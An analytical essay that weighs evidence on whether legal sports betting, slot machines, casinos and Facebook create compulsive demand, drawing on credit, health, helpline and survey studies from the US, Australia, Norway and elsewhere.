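Michael Mandel, chief economist of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, thinks the pandemic may have skewed the academics' results. Edelstein reports that Americans saved nearly 25 percent of their income at one point and 2.5 percent later, and that the federal government put $1.8 trillion into household budgets in between. Mandel instead compared 2019 with 2024. Bankruptcies fell 40 percent in the states that legalized online betting early and 34 percent nationally. Average credit scores rose 1.7 percent in states with online betting and 1.8 percent nationally.

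These figures are evidence against a 12-point fall, but not against a one-point fall. A 12-point fall is about 1.7 percent of a typical score and should have left the betting states clearly behind. The difference between 1.7 and 1.8 percent is about 0.7 points on a score of 700, although rounding makes such a small gap unreliable. Mandel also accepts that his data can't rule out harm to particular groups.

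Goss and Mangrum's descriptive figures allow a similar comparison between early 2018 and early 2025, which leaves out the pandemic years altogether:

| | Change in states that legalized | Change in states that did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median credit score | +16.1 | +17.5 | −1.4 points |
| Behind on any debt | +1.88 | +1.54 | +0.34 percentage points |
| Behind on credit cards | +4.04 | +3.80 | +0.24 percentage points |
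| Behind on car loans | +1.07 | +0.85 | +0.22 percentage points |
| Bankruptcy on record | −2.28 | −2.32 | +0.04 percentage points |

The differences are close to the published estimates, so the pandemic years alone can't have produced those estimates. Credit scores rose everywhere, including in betting states, and the effects are small next to national trends. The comparison would still be misleading if the two groups of states recovered from the pandemic differently.

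In the New York Fed results, credit scores fell by a statistically significant 1.00 point among people over 65, which is odd because they bet little and showed no rise in delinquency. Goss and Mangrum point out that a missed payment lowers a high score by more points than a low one, but that explains little if older people weren't missing more payments. The delinquency results make more sense because they are concentrated among people under 40, whose credit card delinquency rose by 1.02 percentage points and car loan delinquency by 0.55.

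### From the average resident to the average bettor

The 0.31-point rise in delinquency is an intent-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect on those who started betting, Goss and Mangrum divided it by take-up:

effect per new bettor = 0.31 / 0.031 = 10 percentage points

If new bettors began with the average risk of serious delinquency, legalization roughly doubled their risk, from about 11 to 21 percent. Given the statistical uncertainty in the 0.31 estimate alone, the increase could be between 3 and 17 percentage points.

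The formula attributes the whole rise to new bettors, but some people bet before legalization and then bet more, and a bettor's partner may fall behind on their shared loans. It also needs the right number of bettors, and 3.1 percent is probably too low, because it covers only one quarter at a time. A man who bets heavily in the fall, quits in the spring and defaults in the summer is in the delinquency figure but not among the summer's bettors. Other ways of counting bettors give much smaller effects:

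| Who counts as a bettor | Share | Implied rise in delinquency |
|---|---|---|
| New depositors in a given quarter | 3.1% | 10 points |
| Adults who bet online in the past year, Pew survey | 10% | 3.1 points |
| Households that ever bet, Baker and colleagues | 13.9% | 2.2 points |
| Adults who bet online in the past year, S&P survey | 15% | 2.1 points |

The survey percentages include people who would have bet anyway, so the lower figures may be underestimates. The harm seems to have been small for casual bettors and large for people who bet quarter after quarter.

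The results for border counties are harder to explain. In counties near a legal state, participation in betting rose by only 14 percent as much as in the legal states, but delinquency rose by 0.18 points, or 58 percent as much. Dividing 0.18 by the border take-up of 0.44 percent gives 41 percentage points per new bettor, four times the effect in legal states. The 0.18 is not statistically different from zero, so it could be noise. But noise is unlikely to explain the rise in credit card delinquency among people under 40 near the border, which was a statistically significant 1.25 points. Dividing that by the same take-up gives 284 percentage points per new bettor, and no group's delinquency rate can rise by more than 100. Even if young people took up betting at twice the average rate, the result would be 142.

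Goss and Mangrum suggest that legal states spend betting taxes on helplines and support groups, which border residents lack. Those services would have to prevent most of the harm to close a gap this large, and even then a figure above 100 would be impossible. Border residents may also bet cash at in-person sportsbooks, which the deposit data don't include. Or credit in the border counties may have worsened for reasons unrelated to betting, in which case similar factors might have affected the legal states. The rise in delinquency where betting is legal is fairly well supported, but the figure of 10 points per bettor is only a rough guess.

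### Food, and betting as a share of income

After legalization, missed meals appear sooner than bad debts. Guo and colleagues used a federal survey that asked households every two weeks whether they had enough to eat. Among working-age adults without a college degree, legalization reduced the number who did by 2.1 percent. The effect lasted for three to five months of each football season and then faded. The match with the football season is good evidence that betting is the cause, because winter bills and holiday spending also strain families in states without legal betting.

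Guo and her coauthors scaled this to a 10.5 percent decline among active bettors, which implies that a fifth of the group bet. If the share were 3.1 percent, as in Goss and Mangrum, the decline among bettors would be 68 percent. Guo and her coauthors estimate that legalization in nine states left an additional 284,000 households short of food. Financial distress explained the decline better than poor mental health or lost work did.

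Such households' losses matter more as a share of income than in dollars. Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur (2024), in *Online Gambling Policy Effects on Tax Revenue and Irresponsible Gambling*, therefore measured how many gamblers spent more than 1, 5, 10 or 15 percent of their monthly income on gambling, after subtracting winnings. The 1 percent threshold comes from a Canadian review of 11 surveys, in which harm rose more steeply above that level. The researchers tracked 717,724 gamblers for nearly five years and compared each state that legalized with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before legalization.

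Legalization raised the share of gamblers above these thresholds, most of all among those with low incomes. The rise in people spending at least 10 percent of their income was about five times larger in the bottom third of earners than in the top third. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because someone who earns $2,000 a month crosses the 10 percent line at $200 and someone who earns $8,000 crosses it at $800, but the $200 loss may well hurt more.

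Calls to gambling helplines and what Taylor and his coauthors call irresponsible gambling both rose significantly more in states that also legalized online casinos. A casino app lets people bet again within seconds, whereas many sports bets take a whole game to settle, so the result is consistent with speed encouraging people to keep betting. However, only two of the 14 legalizing states in the study, Michigan and Connecticut, introduced online casinos, and other features of those states could explain the difference.

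Helpline calls are better evidence of compulsion than spending is, because most people who call already think something is wrong. Nationally, calls rose from 32,666 in 2019 to 83,660 in 2023. Online searches for help with gambling addiction rose by 23 percent after the 2018 Supreme Court ruling, according to CBS News' *Online searches for gambling addiction surge as sports betting expands, study finds*. But advertising a helpline also leads more people to call it, so a state that legalizes betting and spends some of the tax revenue on a hotline can expect more calls even if no more people have a problem.

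### Diagnoses of gambling disorder

Doctors can diagnose gambling disorder when someone has at least four of nine symptoms within a year. The symptoms include chasing losses, hiding the gambling, and trying and failing to control it. Of the outcomes in this research, this diagnosis comes closest to the definition of compulsive demand.

*Gambling Disorder Diagnoses Have Risen More Than 60% in States That Legalized* (Bartelt, Cox and colleagues, 2026) is a study by Epic Research, part of the health-records company Epic. Two teams independently analyzed records covering more than 197 million adults. Between early 2018 and early 2026, the quarterly rate of diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.8 per 100,000 patients in states that legalized sports betting and fell from 3.1 to 2.2 in the other states. Relative to the other states, the rate in states that legalized therefore rose by 2.7 per 100,000 (the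 difference-in-differences). The rate more than doubled among adults under 30.

The two groups started almost level and then moved apart, which suggests that legal betting increased diagnoses, but the timing of the rise weakens that evidence. Diagnoses rose at about the same time across the legalizing states, whether a state had legalized in 2018 or years later. If legal betting caused the rise, it should have started later where betting started later. Bartelt and her coauthors suggest that prediction markets might account for the shared timing, but that would not explain why the rate fell in the other states, where residents could use the same markets.

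The American Gaming Association, which represents the casino and betting industry, offers another explanation. It says in The New York Sun's *Gambling Disorder Diagnoses Jump 60 Percent in States That Legalized Sports Betting* that more screening and greater awareness of where to get help may have raised the count. According to the National Council on Problem Gambling, about 1 percent of US adults, or 1,000 in every 100,000, have a severe gambling problem in a given year. If doctors went from recording 3 of those 1,000 cases each quarter to recording 4.8, that would account for the entire increase without any new cases.

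If awareness had spread nationwide, diagnoses should have risen everywhere, but they fell in states that hadn't legalized betting. Awareness could explain the difference only if it grew mainly in the legalizing states, which is possible because they had betting taxes to spend on it. Most health providers don't screen for gambling problems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *‘The next opioid epidemic’*. That makes a large increase in screening unlikely, but it also means that even a small increase would raise diagnoses considerably. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking a random sample of residents about their symptoms, as Massachusetts did when it opened casinos.

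Awareness is a weaker explanation for emergency visits, since few people go to an emergency room because of an awareness campaign. Semuels (2026) reports in *Gambling Is Sending More People to the ER* that emergency visits for gambling disorder in Ontario doubled after the province legalized bets on single games in 2022, and that almost a third of them led to a hospital stay. The researchers compared the number of visits with a projection from earlier years, and had no comparison province where the law hadn't changed. Ontario also expanded private online gambling in general, according to Thompson (2026) in *ER Visits For Gambling Disorders Double After Online Betting Markets Legalized*. The rise therefore can't be attributed to sports betting alone, though its size makes chance or a gradual trend an unlikely explanation. It was concentrated among boys and men aged 10 to 44.

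### Depression, drinking and suicide

Gambling problems often occur alongside depression and anxiety, so researchers have also looked for harm outside gambling clinics. The largest US study, by Benjamin Westermeyer of Johns Hopkins and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. It uses insurance claims from 2016 to 2023 for adults with employer coverage to compare 22 states that legalized online betting with 13 that had no legal sports betting (Dolan, 2026, *Is legal online sports betting tied to rising anxiety and depression treatment?*).

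Outpatient visits and prescriptions for depression and anxiety rose after legalization. The increase was as much as 7.2 percent, according to the headline of Tupikova (2026), *Johns Hopkins Study Ties Legal Online Sports Betting to Up to 7.2%*. The increases grew over several years and were most consistent among men. Emergency visits and hospital stays for the same conditions did not change significantly. The Ontario result concerns visits for gambling disorder itself, so the two findings are compatible.

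New bettors alone are unlikely to account for a 7.2 percent rise. If the whole rise came from the 3.1 percent of people who newly deposit in a given quarter, and they started with average rates of treatment, their rate would have to more than triple, rising by 232 percent (7.2/3.1). People with gambling disorder have depression and anxiety at three times the usual rate, so nearly every new bettor would have to resemble someone with the disorder. If 13.9 percent of people are affected, the required rise is 52 percent, which is still large. Some of the effect could fall on partners and parents, which is partly why Westermeyer's team included women. Even so, the top of the range probably reflects something besides betting. The study also leaves out people without employer insurance, including those who lost their jobs, so it may miss some of the worst cases.

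The evidence on drinking is weaker. Dasgupta and Ghimire (2026), in *Gambling and Substance Use*, found no effect on smoking or drinking among adults as a whole. Among men aged 35 and under who already binge drank, they found that legal online betting added 0.46 binge days a month to an average of 4.6, an increase of about 10 percent. Young men bet the most, so they are the right group to check. But the study tested ten measures of drinking and smoking across several groups, and with that many tests, one or two will often look significant by chance.

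Studies of mental health and suicide differ on which age groups suffer. Dasgupta and Ghimire cite research by Couture and colleagues in which poor mental health became 5.5 percentage points less likely among men aged 18 to 24 and 3.8 points more likely among men aged 30 to 34. *Sports Betting Legalisation and Suicide Mortality* (2026), a conference paper, finds no detectable change in suicides overall, but an increase of about 2 per 100,000 a year among males aged 15 to 34 and a decrease of about 2.4 among males aged 35 to 54. Taylor and his coauthors also found no overall rise in suicides.

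Until someone replicates the differences by age, the null result overall is a safer finding than the increase among young men. That increase was largest in states that had only online betting, which fits the idea that easy access does harm. But it came soon after legalization, while serious delinquency took a year to develop, so mounting debt is unlikely to explain it. Anyone who attributes the increase to betting should also explain why the same method shows betting reducing deaths among middle-aged men. The paper finds that decrease only in financially secure states, which doesn't explain why it happened.

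### Telling compulsion from losing money

A person in full control of their betting can lose money, miss a car payment and then stop, so credit scores and delinquency can't distinguish a bad gamble from a compulsive one. In a nationally representative survey from early 2025, Fulford found that online sports bettors did not have significantly lower financial wellbeing than others, although they carried more credit card debt from month to month. They also had higher incomes than non-gamblers and might have been expected to be better off, so the survey doesn't rule out financial harm. These financial measures also don't show whether the bettors wanted to stop.

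Food shortage comes closer to showing use despite recognized harm. A family that runs short of food in one football season knows the risk by the next, so continuing to bet would count. Guo and her coauthors found that the shortages returned with the season, but state averages can't show whether the same families were affected each time. The average would look the same if those families had stopped betting and new bettors had run short instead.

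Heavy spending, like heavy use, doesn't prove compulsion. Taylor and his coauthors acknowledge that they don't measure addiction directly, and they cite an earlier study in which betting records could not identify problem gamblers with reasonable accuracy. The records can still show who responds to marketing. Narayanan and Manchanda, whom they also cite, estimated that 8 percent of casino gamblers behaved as if addicted and were more than twice as responsive to casino promotions as other gamblers.

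The best remaining signs of compulsion are diagnoses, helpline calls and emergency visits for gambling disorder. Studies of debt and food had better comparisons than studies of diagnoses and emergency visits, so the evidence that legal betting causes some people financial harm is stronger than the evidence that it makes betting compulsive. Still, help-seeking rose on several different measures, and if compulsive betting did not rise, greater awareness would have to explain all of these increases. Legalization more likely than not increased compulsive betting, but nobody has a credible estimate of how much.

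Any verdict on legalization depends partly on how much of the betting comes from people who have tried to quit and failed. Dolan mentions a 2026 economic analysis that finds legal sports betting has a net benefit, after social costs, if it is well regulated. Economists usually assume that a purchase is worth at least its price to the buyer. That assumption doesn't hold for bettors who have been unable to quit, so a $100 deposit from one of them may belong with the costs.

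## Slot machines and casinos: more access and less access

Legal sports betting is still too new in most of the United States to show what happens to compulsive gambling after ten or twenty years. Slot machines and casinos have a longer record. Researchers in Australia and New Zealand have surveyed residents about gambling problems since 1991, and Massachusetts surveyed random samples of adults before and after its first casinos opened. Norway reduced access in 2007 by removing slot machines from shops and bus stations.

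Most of this research counts problem gamblers, meaning people who score above a threshold on a questionnaire about their gambling and the trouble it causes. Greater awareness of treatment distorts these counts less than counts of diagnoses or helpline calls.

### Exposure, adaptation and adoption

Researchers disagree about how a state's first casino affects its number of problem gamblers. According to the exposure account, which many of them call the access hypothesis, problems rise in proportion to access and stay high as long as access does. According to the adaptation account, problems rise at first and then level off or fall. *The Relationship Between Physical Availability of Gambling and Gambling Behaviour* (Zoglauer, Czernecka and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons for this later change, citing LaPlante and Shaffer (2007): the novelty wears off, people learn from their own and others'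 losses, and prevention and treatment catch up.

On the adoption account, the casino does not make anyone's gambling worse. People who already gamble too much are, on this view, the first to try anything new, so a survey of the casino's customers finds many problem gamblers even though the state as a whole has no more than before. *Adoption, Adaptation or Exposure?* (Hing, Rockloff and Browne, 2023) considers all three accounts for new digital forms of gambling.

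| Account | Problem gambling in the whole population | Problem gambling among users of the new product | If the product disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Rises and stays up | High, because use causes problems | Problems fall |
| Adaptation | Rises, then levels off or falls | High at first, then lower | Problems fall, but by less if people had already adjusted |
| Adoption | Does not change | High from the start, because people with problems arrive first | Problems move to another product |

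Exposure means that the product creates compulsive demand, and adaptation means that it does so temporarily. Adoption means that compulsive demand moves from older products. Since all three predict many problem gamblers among early users, a survey of users alone can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires surveys of the whole population over several years, preferably with the same people each time.

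Only two of the 27 studies that Zoglauer and her coauthors reviewed were longitudinal. They found support for both exposure and adaptation. An earlier review they cite found that 12 of 34 outcomes got worse after gambling expanded, while the rest stayed the same or improved.

### More machines in Australia and New Zealand

Exposure and adaptation can both be true at once. Storer, Abbott and Stubbs (2009), in *Access or adaptation?*, gathered 34 surveys of problem gambling from Australia and New Zealand, where most slot machines stand in pubs and clubs. They dropped two surveys with odd results and compared the rest by year and by number of machines per adult. With rounded coefficients, they found

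prevalence = constant + 82 × machines per adult − 0.09 × years

Here prevalence is the percentage of adults who are problem gamblers. The 82 means that each extra machine comes with about 0.8 more problem gamblers (95 percent range 0.6 to 1.0). The last term means that prevalence falls by 0.09 percentage points a year (range 0.04 to 0.14) where the density of machines stays the same.

Suppose a town of 100,000 adults installs 500 machines. The equation predicts about 410 more problem gamblers, or 0.41 percent of adults. If the town then adds no more machines, the number falls by 90 a year and is back where it started after four and a half years. But if the town keeps adding about 110 machines a year, the increase from new machines offsets the yearly decline, so the number stays level and residents might conclude that the machines do no harm.

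The surveys look a little like that second case. Without an extreme result from 1991, prevalence showed no trend over time, even though machines were spreading quickly. The yearly fall appeared only when Storer and his coauthors held the density of machines constant.

Problem gambling can fall while the machines stay, because the number of problem gamblers depends on both how many people develop a problem each year and how long it lasts. If 100 people in a town develop a problem each year and it lasts four years, the town has 400 problem gamblers at any time. If it lasts three years, the town has 300, even though the machines harm as many new people as before.

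Gambling problems may get shorter because people recover or find treatment. Storer and colleagues cite a seven-year study in which most regular gamblers cut back sharply or switched to other games, mainly lotteries. But problems also end when gamblers run out of money, face criminal charges or kill themselves. Stubbs and Storer, two of the three researchers, wrote in their 2009 *Gambling Inquiry Submission* to the Australian government's Productivity Commission that the yearly fall could simply reflect how hard it is to pay for a gambling problem. "Adaptation" is a misleading name for a fall with that cause. A machine that ruins someone within three years has still created compulsive demand, even if that person no longer counts as a problem gambler afterwards.

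The three researchers also checked whether problem gambling levels off once an area has enough machines. They found no clear sign of this at any density in the data, and took that as evidence against part of the adaptation account. Zoglauer and her coauthors call this kind of leveling off satiation and treat it as separate from adaptation. People could adapt to machines over the years even if each additional machine did as much harm as the last, so the lack of leveling off doesn't count against adaptation.

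The 0.8 figure probably overstates each machine's effect. Owners have good reason to put machines where people already like to gamble, so some of the demand may have attracted the machines. The straight lines also can't hold everywhere, since after 2007 the equation predicts a negative number of problem gamblers in places without machines.

Comparing places by money lost gives a similar but less certain answer. In 41 surveys of 267,367 adults in Australian states and territories between 1994 and 2015, problem gambling was 1.35 times as common (95 percent range 1.04 to 1.74) for each additional 1 percent of household income that residents lost on machines and in casinos. That would raise the average rate from 0.9 to 1.2 percent of adults. With fixed corrections for survey method taken from earlier research, the estimate fell to 1.29 (0.98 to 1.72), a range that includes no effect.

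Sampling error accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation among those 41 surveys. The rest came from differences in method, place and year. Storer and his coauthors assumed that sampling error would far outweigh differences in method, so their range of 0.6 to 1.0 is probably too narrow.

Harm can also grow faster than gambling. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) cites research that found that when Britain introduced a national lottery, average spending on gambling doubled and the share of households that spent excessively quadrupled. Most households spend little and a few spend a lot. If every household doubles its spending, all those that were spending more than half the threshold for excessive spending will cross it.

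### Casinos in Massachusetts

A slot parlor opened in Massachusetts in 2015, followed by a casino in Springfield in 2018 and another near Boston in 2019. The state's gaming commission paid for a University of Massachusetts research project, SEIGMA, to survey residents before and after these openings. SEIGMA surveyed 9,578 adults in 2013 and 2014 and 6,293 in 2021 and 2022, according to its *Current Trends in Gambling, Sports Betting and Problem Gambling in Massachusetts, 2022-2024* (2025). People usually count as problem gamblers on its questionnaire only if they report both a harm and some loss of control, which is close to the definition of compulsive demand.

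UMass Amherst's *Problem Gambling May Be on the Rise Among Monthly Gamblers in Massachusetts* reports that about 2 percent of adults had a gambling problem both before and after the casinos opened. This is evidence against a large exposure effect and weaker evidence against a moderate one, though surveys of this size could miss a change of less than about 0.4 percentage points. Residents could already drive to casinos in Connecticut and Rhode Island, so for many the new casinos only shortened the trip. Fewer people gambled in 2021 than in 2013, probably because of the pandemic. Problem gambling could also have risen after 2015 and fallen again before the second survey, as the adaptation account predicts.

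Studies of other casinos are no more decisive. In *Increased accessibility leads to greater harm* (Wikström, 2017), Ingeborg Rossow of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health counts six studies of places that added casinos. Three found more gambling problems and three were inconclusive.

SEIGMA also ran online surveys, and their results look much worse. Among people who gambled at least once a month, 12.7 percent had a gambling problem in 2014, 20.9 percent in 2022 and 25.6 percent in 2023. In 2024 the figure was 23.2 percent in the spring and 28.0 percent in the fall.

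The two sets of numbers differ partly because they have different denominators. If 400 out of 1,000 adults gamble every month and 20 have a problem, the rate is 2 percent of adults but 5 percent of monthly gamblers. If 200 casual players then stop gambling, the same 20 people are still 2 percent of adults but are now 10 percent of monthly gamblers, so the second rate doubles with no new problem gamblers. Rachel Volberg, who leads SEIGMA, thinks the pandemic had a similar effect, because it probably discouraged recreational gamblers more than people at risk of a problem.

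But the choice of denominator explains only part of the gap. SEIGMA's counts make it possible to calculate problem gamblers as a share of everyone in each online panel:

| Panel | People in panel | Monthly gamblers | Problem gamblers | Share of monthly gamblers | Share of whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 3,038 | 1,631 | 341 | 20.9% | 11.2% |
| March 2023 | 3,215 | 1,866 | 478 | 25.6% | 14.9% |
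| Spring 2024 | 3,241 | 1,916 | 445 | 23.2% | 13.7% |
| Fall 2024 | 2,806 | 1,577 | 442 | 28.0% | 15.8% |

Even as a share of the whole panel, problem gambling was five to eight times as common as in the general population. This is because people choose to join online panels, in return for small rewards, and those who join have higher rates of gambling, drug use and mental health problems than other adults. SEIGMA therefore warns against using the panels to estimate how common problem gambling is, but considers them useful for spotting changes among heavy gamblers.

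The rise between 2022 and 2023 is hard to explain. A drop in casual players can't be the reason, because the share of the panel that gambled monthly went up. Legal sports betting can't explain much of it either. The 2023 survey covered the previous year, but the team ran it in March, about two months after casinos began taking sports bets and the same month online betting started. Participation also rose in 10 of 12 kinds of gambling, not just sports betting. Gamblers may have been returning to old habits after the pandemic, or the 2023 panel may have attracted heavier gamblers, since SEIGMA questioned different people each time. The two 2024 results don't show a clear further rise.

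Volberg suspects that advertising and news coverage of sports betting drew in or brought back people who were "already vulnerable". That is close to the adoption account and would fit a flat rate in the population alongside worsening figures for heavy gamblers. But the panels can't confirm it, because they don't show which bettors had a problem before they took up the new product.

### Why taking a product away is a better test

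Removing a product should help distinguish latent demand from created demand, which look the same at launch. A man who wanted to gamble before his supermarket had a slot machine will still want to after it is gone, and he has a reason to look for another way. If he wanted to gamble because he walked past the machine every day, the desire should fade, though habit may sustain it for a while. Displaced demand should return to whatever the machine replaced.

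A removal is also easier to study than a launch, because researchers can interview users beforehand and return to the same people afterward. Before a launch, nobody knows who will take up the product, and launch advertising can confuse the result.

The test can still mislead. Someone with a strong latent want and no substitute will also stop playing, so a drop in gambling is weak evidence unless people have alternatives within reach. A want that a product created may also outlast the product, so if people look for a substitute for years, the want could have existed before the product or been deeply learned from it.

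*Changes in sports gambling behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic in Canada* notes that research on gambling availability has dealt almost exclusively with expanded access. In 2017, Rossow knew of only four studied cases of reduced access: two American, one Norwegian and one Swiss. The Swiss case was hard to interpret because Switzerland added casinos when it banned slot machines.

### Norway removes its slot machines

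Norwegian slot machine gambling grew dramatically in the 1990s, when new technology arrived and the government loosened its rules, as Rossow and Hansen (2016) recount in *Gambling and gambling policy in Norway*. By 2001 the country had about 19,000 machines, run by more than 100 private operators in shopping centers, grocery stores and bus stations. The government decided to give the state gambling company a monopoly. The operators sued, and because the case took years, the changes came in steps. Norway banned banknote acceptors from July 2006, so the machines took only coins, and removed the machines a year later. From 2009 the state company installed about a fifth as many new machines, with personal player cards and limits on losses.

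The banknote ban shows that a small change to a product can reduce its use even when people still have access to it. For *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines* (2010), Hansen and Rossow surveyed about 20,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 each year from 2004 to 2006. Nothing changed significantly between the first two surveys. After the ban, pupils played slot machines 20 percent less often, the share who played frequently fell by 26 percent, and the share with a gambling problem fell by 20 percent. Overall gambling fell by 10 percent, so pupils did not simply move their play to other games.

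Because the period before the ban was flat, an existing downward trend is unlikely to explain the improvement, and the samples were large. But there was no comparison country, and public concern about gambling addiction was growing at the time. Among adults, however, problem gambling did not change after the banknote ban and fell only after the machines disappeared, according to *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway* (Rossow, 2014). The full removal had mixed results for young people.

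*Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) reports on 1,293 adults who had played the machines and were surveyed twice in 2007. After the ban, they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems. The study found no sign of an illegal market in machines or of a switch to other games. Other gambling also fell, perhaps because trips to the slot machines had led to other bets. Even people at risk of a gambling problem cut back, which is hard to reconcile with the adoption account, since they should have been the first to find a replacement.

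Some of the improvement may have happened without the ban. People who have recently been playing a lot tend to be playing less when researchers ask again, because heavy spells end. The second round also came within months of the removal, so it can't show whether players found substitutes later.

### Where the players went

Engebø and colleagues looked at a longer period. They combined twice-yearly phone surveys of 28,251 Norwegians from 2005 to 2018 and estimated how many had taken part in each kind of gambling in the past year:

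| Kind of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or their replacements | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |

Some players switched to other gambling after the ban. More women went to bingo halls, which still had games that resembled the old machines. Use of foreign gambling websites also rose, although it was already rising before the machines disappeared. Together, the two increases came to 1.2 percentage points, but slot machine play fell by 17.2 points.

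More than 90 percent of slot players also played other games, and participation figures don't show whether they spent more on those games. Revenue gives a rough answer. Gambling companies in Norway took 11.7 billion kroner from players in 2005, of which slot machines accounted for 45 percent, or about 5.3 billion. By 2008 the total had fallen to 7.9 billion. If slot machines earned nothing that year, revenue from everything else rose from 6.4 to 7.9 billion. Even if all of that increase came from former slot players, it replaced only 28 percent of what the machines had taken. Some of the increase was probably inflation and ordinary growth, but the totals may also miss money that went to foreign websites.

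Most of the money did not go to other recorded gambling, although Norwegians could play slot machines on foreign websites, bet on sports or go to a bingo hall. That suggests much of the demand depended on having a machine in the grocery store. The low use of the replacement machines also supports this. There were about a fifth as many machines as before, but fewer than a tenth as many people played them. If many Norwegians had been waiting for slot machines to return, more of them should have come back, though the player cards and loss limits may have put some off.

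Finland saw a similar result when it restricted its slot machines between 2019 and 2022. Total gambling with the state monopoly fell, and online games did not make up the difference, according to *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling*. That study had no data on offshore sites either.

Compulsive gambling seems to have fallen in Norway as well, but the evidence is less consistent. Calls to the national helpline dropped from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, a fall of 69 percent, about twice the fall in revenue. Calls rose again when the new machines arrived, though not to the old level. This later rise makes the pattern harder to dismiss than a single drop would be. Rossow cautions that people may also have lost interest in the helpline once it was no longer new.

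In surveys that used the same questionnaire, the share of Norwegians with at least a moderate risk of problem gambling fell from 5.5 percent in 2005 to 3.6 percent in 2008, then rose to 4.4 percent in 2010 and fell to 3.0 percent in 2013. The research institute SINTEF used a different questionnaire and found no significant change in problem gambling between its surveys before and after the ban. Response rates were low and falling, and the surveys did not all question the same kinds of people, so small differences between surveys are weak evidence of a real change.

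Removing one product did not keep the rate down permanently. It was back at 4.5 percent by 2019, after online gambling had spread to mobile phones. The next survey found the lowest level on record, which a Norwegian regulator attributed to stricter rules, according to Science Norway's *Foreign gaming companies were banned from advertising*.

One clinic's experience seems to count against the adoption account. Researchers in Bergen interviewed 99 patients in treatment for gambling before and after the ban, according to Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems*. Patient numbers fell at first but soon recovered, and the later patients gambled online and had larger debts. They were mostly not the old slot players. They were younger and better educated, and more of them had families to support. If slot players had simply moved online, the later patients should have been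 the same kinds of people as the earlier ones. More likely, online gambling was creating or attracting problem gamblers of its own. The recovery in patient numbers doesn't help decide between these explanations, because a clinic with places to fill will find patients either way.

The best evidence that some demand survived comes from people who had played the machines. Interviews in 2009 for SINTEF's *Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits and the Influence of the Ban* suggested that about half of slot players had greatly reduced their gambling or quit, while the other half gambled as much as before or more. SINTEF interviewed only 48 gamblers, 29 of whom said they had a gambling problem, so these proportions describe troubled players better than ordinary ones.

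The ban removed a compulsion that the people who quit had not managed to end while the machines were there. Those who carried on still wanted to gamble two years later, even when no machine was nearby. They may have been gamblers before the machines spread in the 1990s, or they may have picked up the habit on the machines and kept it without them. To tell which, the interviewers would have needed to know how these people gambled before they first played a slot machine.

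## Facebook: habit and self-control in a free product

Slot machines and betting apps take their users' money, so some of the harm they do turns up in bank records and credit reports. Facebook, like the basic version of most chatbots, is free and takes only its users' time. Its owner can sell more advertising the longer people stay. Allcott and colleagues point out that social media resembles gambling apps in that people can use it at any hour and companies constantly refine it through A/B tests, in which they show different versions to different users and compare the results.

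Both kinds of evidence also exist for Facebook. It reached American colleges on different dates, much as states legalized betting at different times, and experimenters later paid people to use it less.

### A new website reaches the colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it added colleges gradually, and students could join only with an email address from one of those colleges. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this rollout to estimate Facebook's effect on students' mental health. They worked out when it arrived at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, and combined those dates with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008.

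Braghieri and his coauthors used difference-in-differences, with colleges in place of states. Selective colleges got Facebook first, and their students reported worse mental health even before it arrived, but the subtraction cancels out a constant gap. A gap that was already widening would bias the estimate, and they found no sign of one in the semesters before Facebook arrived.

After Facebook arrived at a college, an index of students' poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations (95 percent range about 0.02 to 0.15). A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical student is from the average. The rise is equivalent to depression increasing by 2 percentage points from a base of 25 percent, or to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. It was larger among students who had had access for longer, even among those who attended the same college and answered the same survey.

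This is an intent-to-treat effect because the survey did not record who had an account. About 85 percent of students at colleges with access had joined by September 2005, so the effect per user is about 0.085/0.85 = 0.10, assuming Facebook did not affect the students who hadn't joined. This calculation is much more reliable than the one for bettors because take-up was so high.

Two findings count against the objection that students had only become more willing to admit to problems, which the gambling industry also raises about diagnoses. Students skipped the mental health questions as often as before, and they reported no more drug use or sexual assault, which people are also reluctant to disclose. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a blog post that harshly criticizes most research in this field, counts the study among the few whose designs may support causal claims.

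The harm probably did not come from compulsion. Facebook had no feed ranked by an algorithm at the time, and Braghieri and his coauthors attribute the effect mainly to unfavorable comparisons with other students. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus or carried credit card debt. After Facebook arrived, students also thought their peers drank more, although reported drinking changed much less. The share who had trouble with the internet or computer games rose by around 5 percent, which could be due to chance. A product can make people depressed without making them lose control of their use, so a rise in depression does not show that demand was compulsive.

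### A temporary payment to use less

Habit and self-control are easier to study when researchers can record what each person does. In spring 2020 Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their phone use with an app. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day combined.

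A randomly chosen quarter of the participants received a temporary payment for cutting back. They heard about it three weeks in advance. Then, for three weeks, they earned $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use, up to $150. Compared with people who got no such offer, their use changed like this:

| Three-week period | Change in daily use |
|---|---|
| Payment announced but not yet available | −5 minutes |
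| Payment available | −56 minutes |
| First three weeks after the payment ended | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

The 56-minute drop shows that much of the use was worth little to the users, who gave up 39 percent of it for $2.50 an hour. A third of the reduction lasted for three weeks after the payment ended. This is evidence of habit, because use would have returned to normal at once if it depended only on current prices and tastes.

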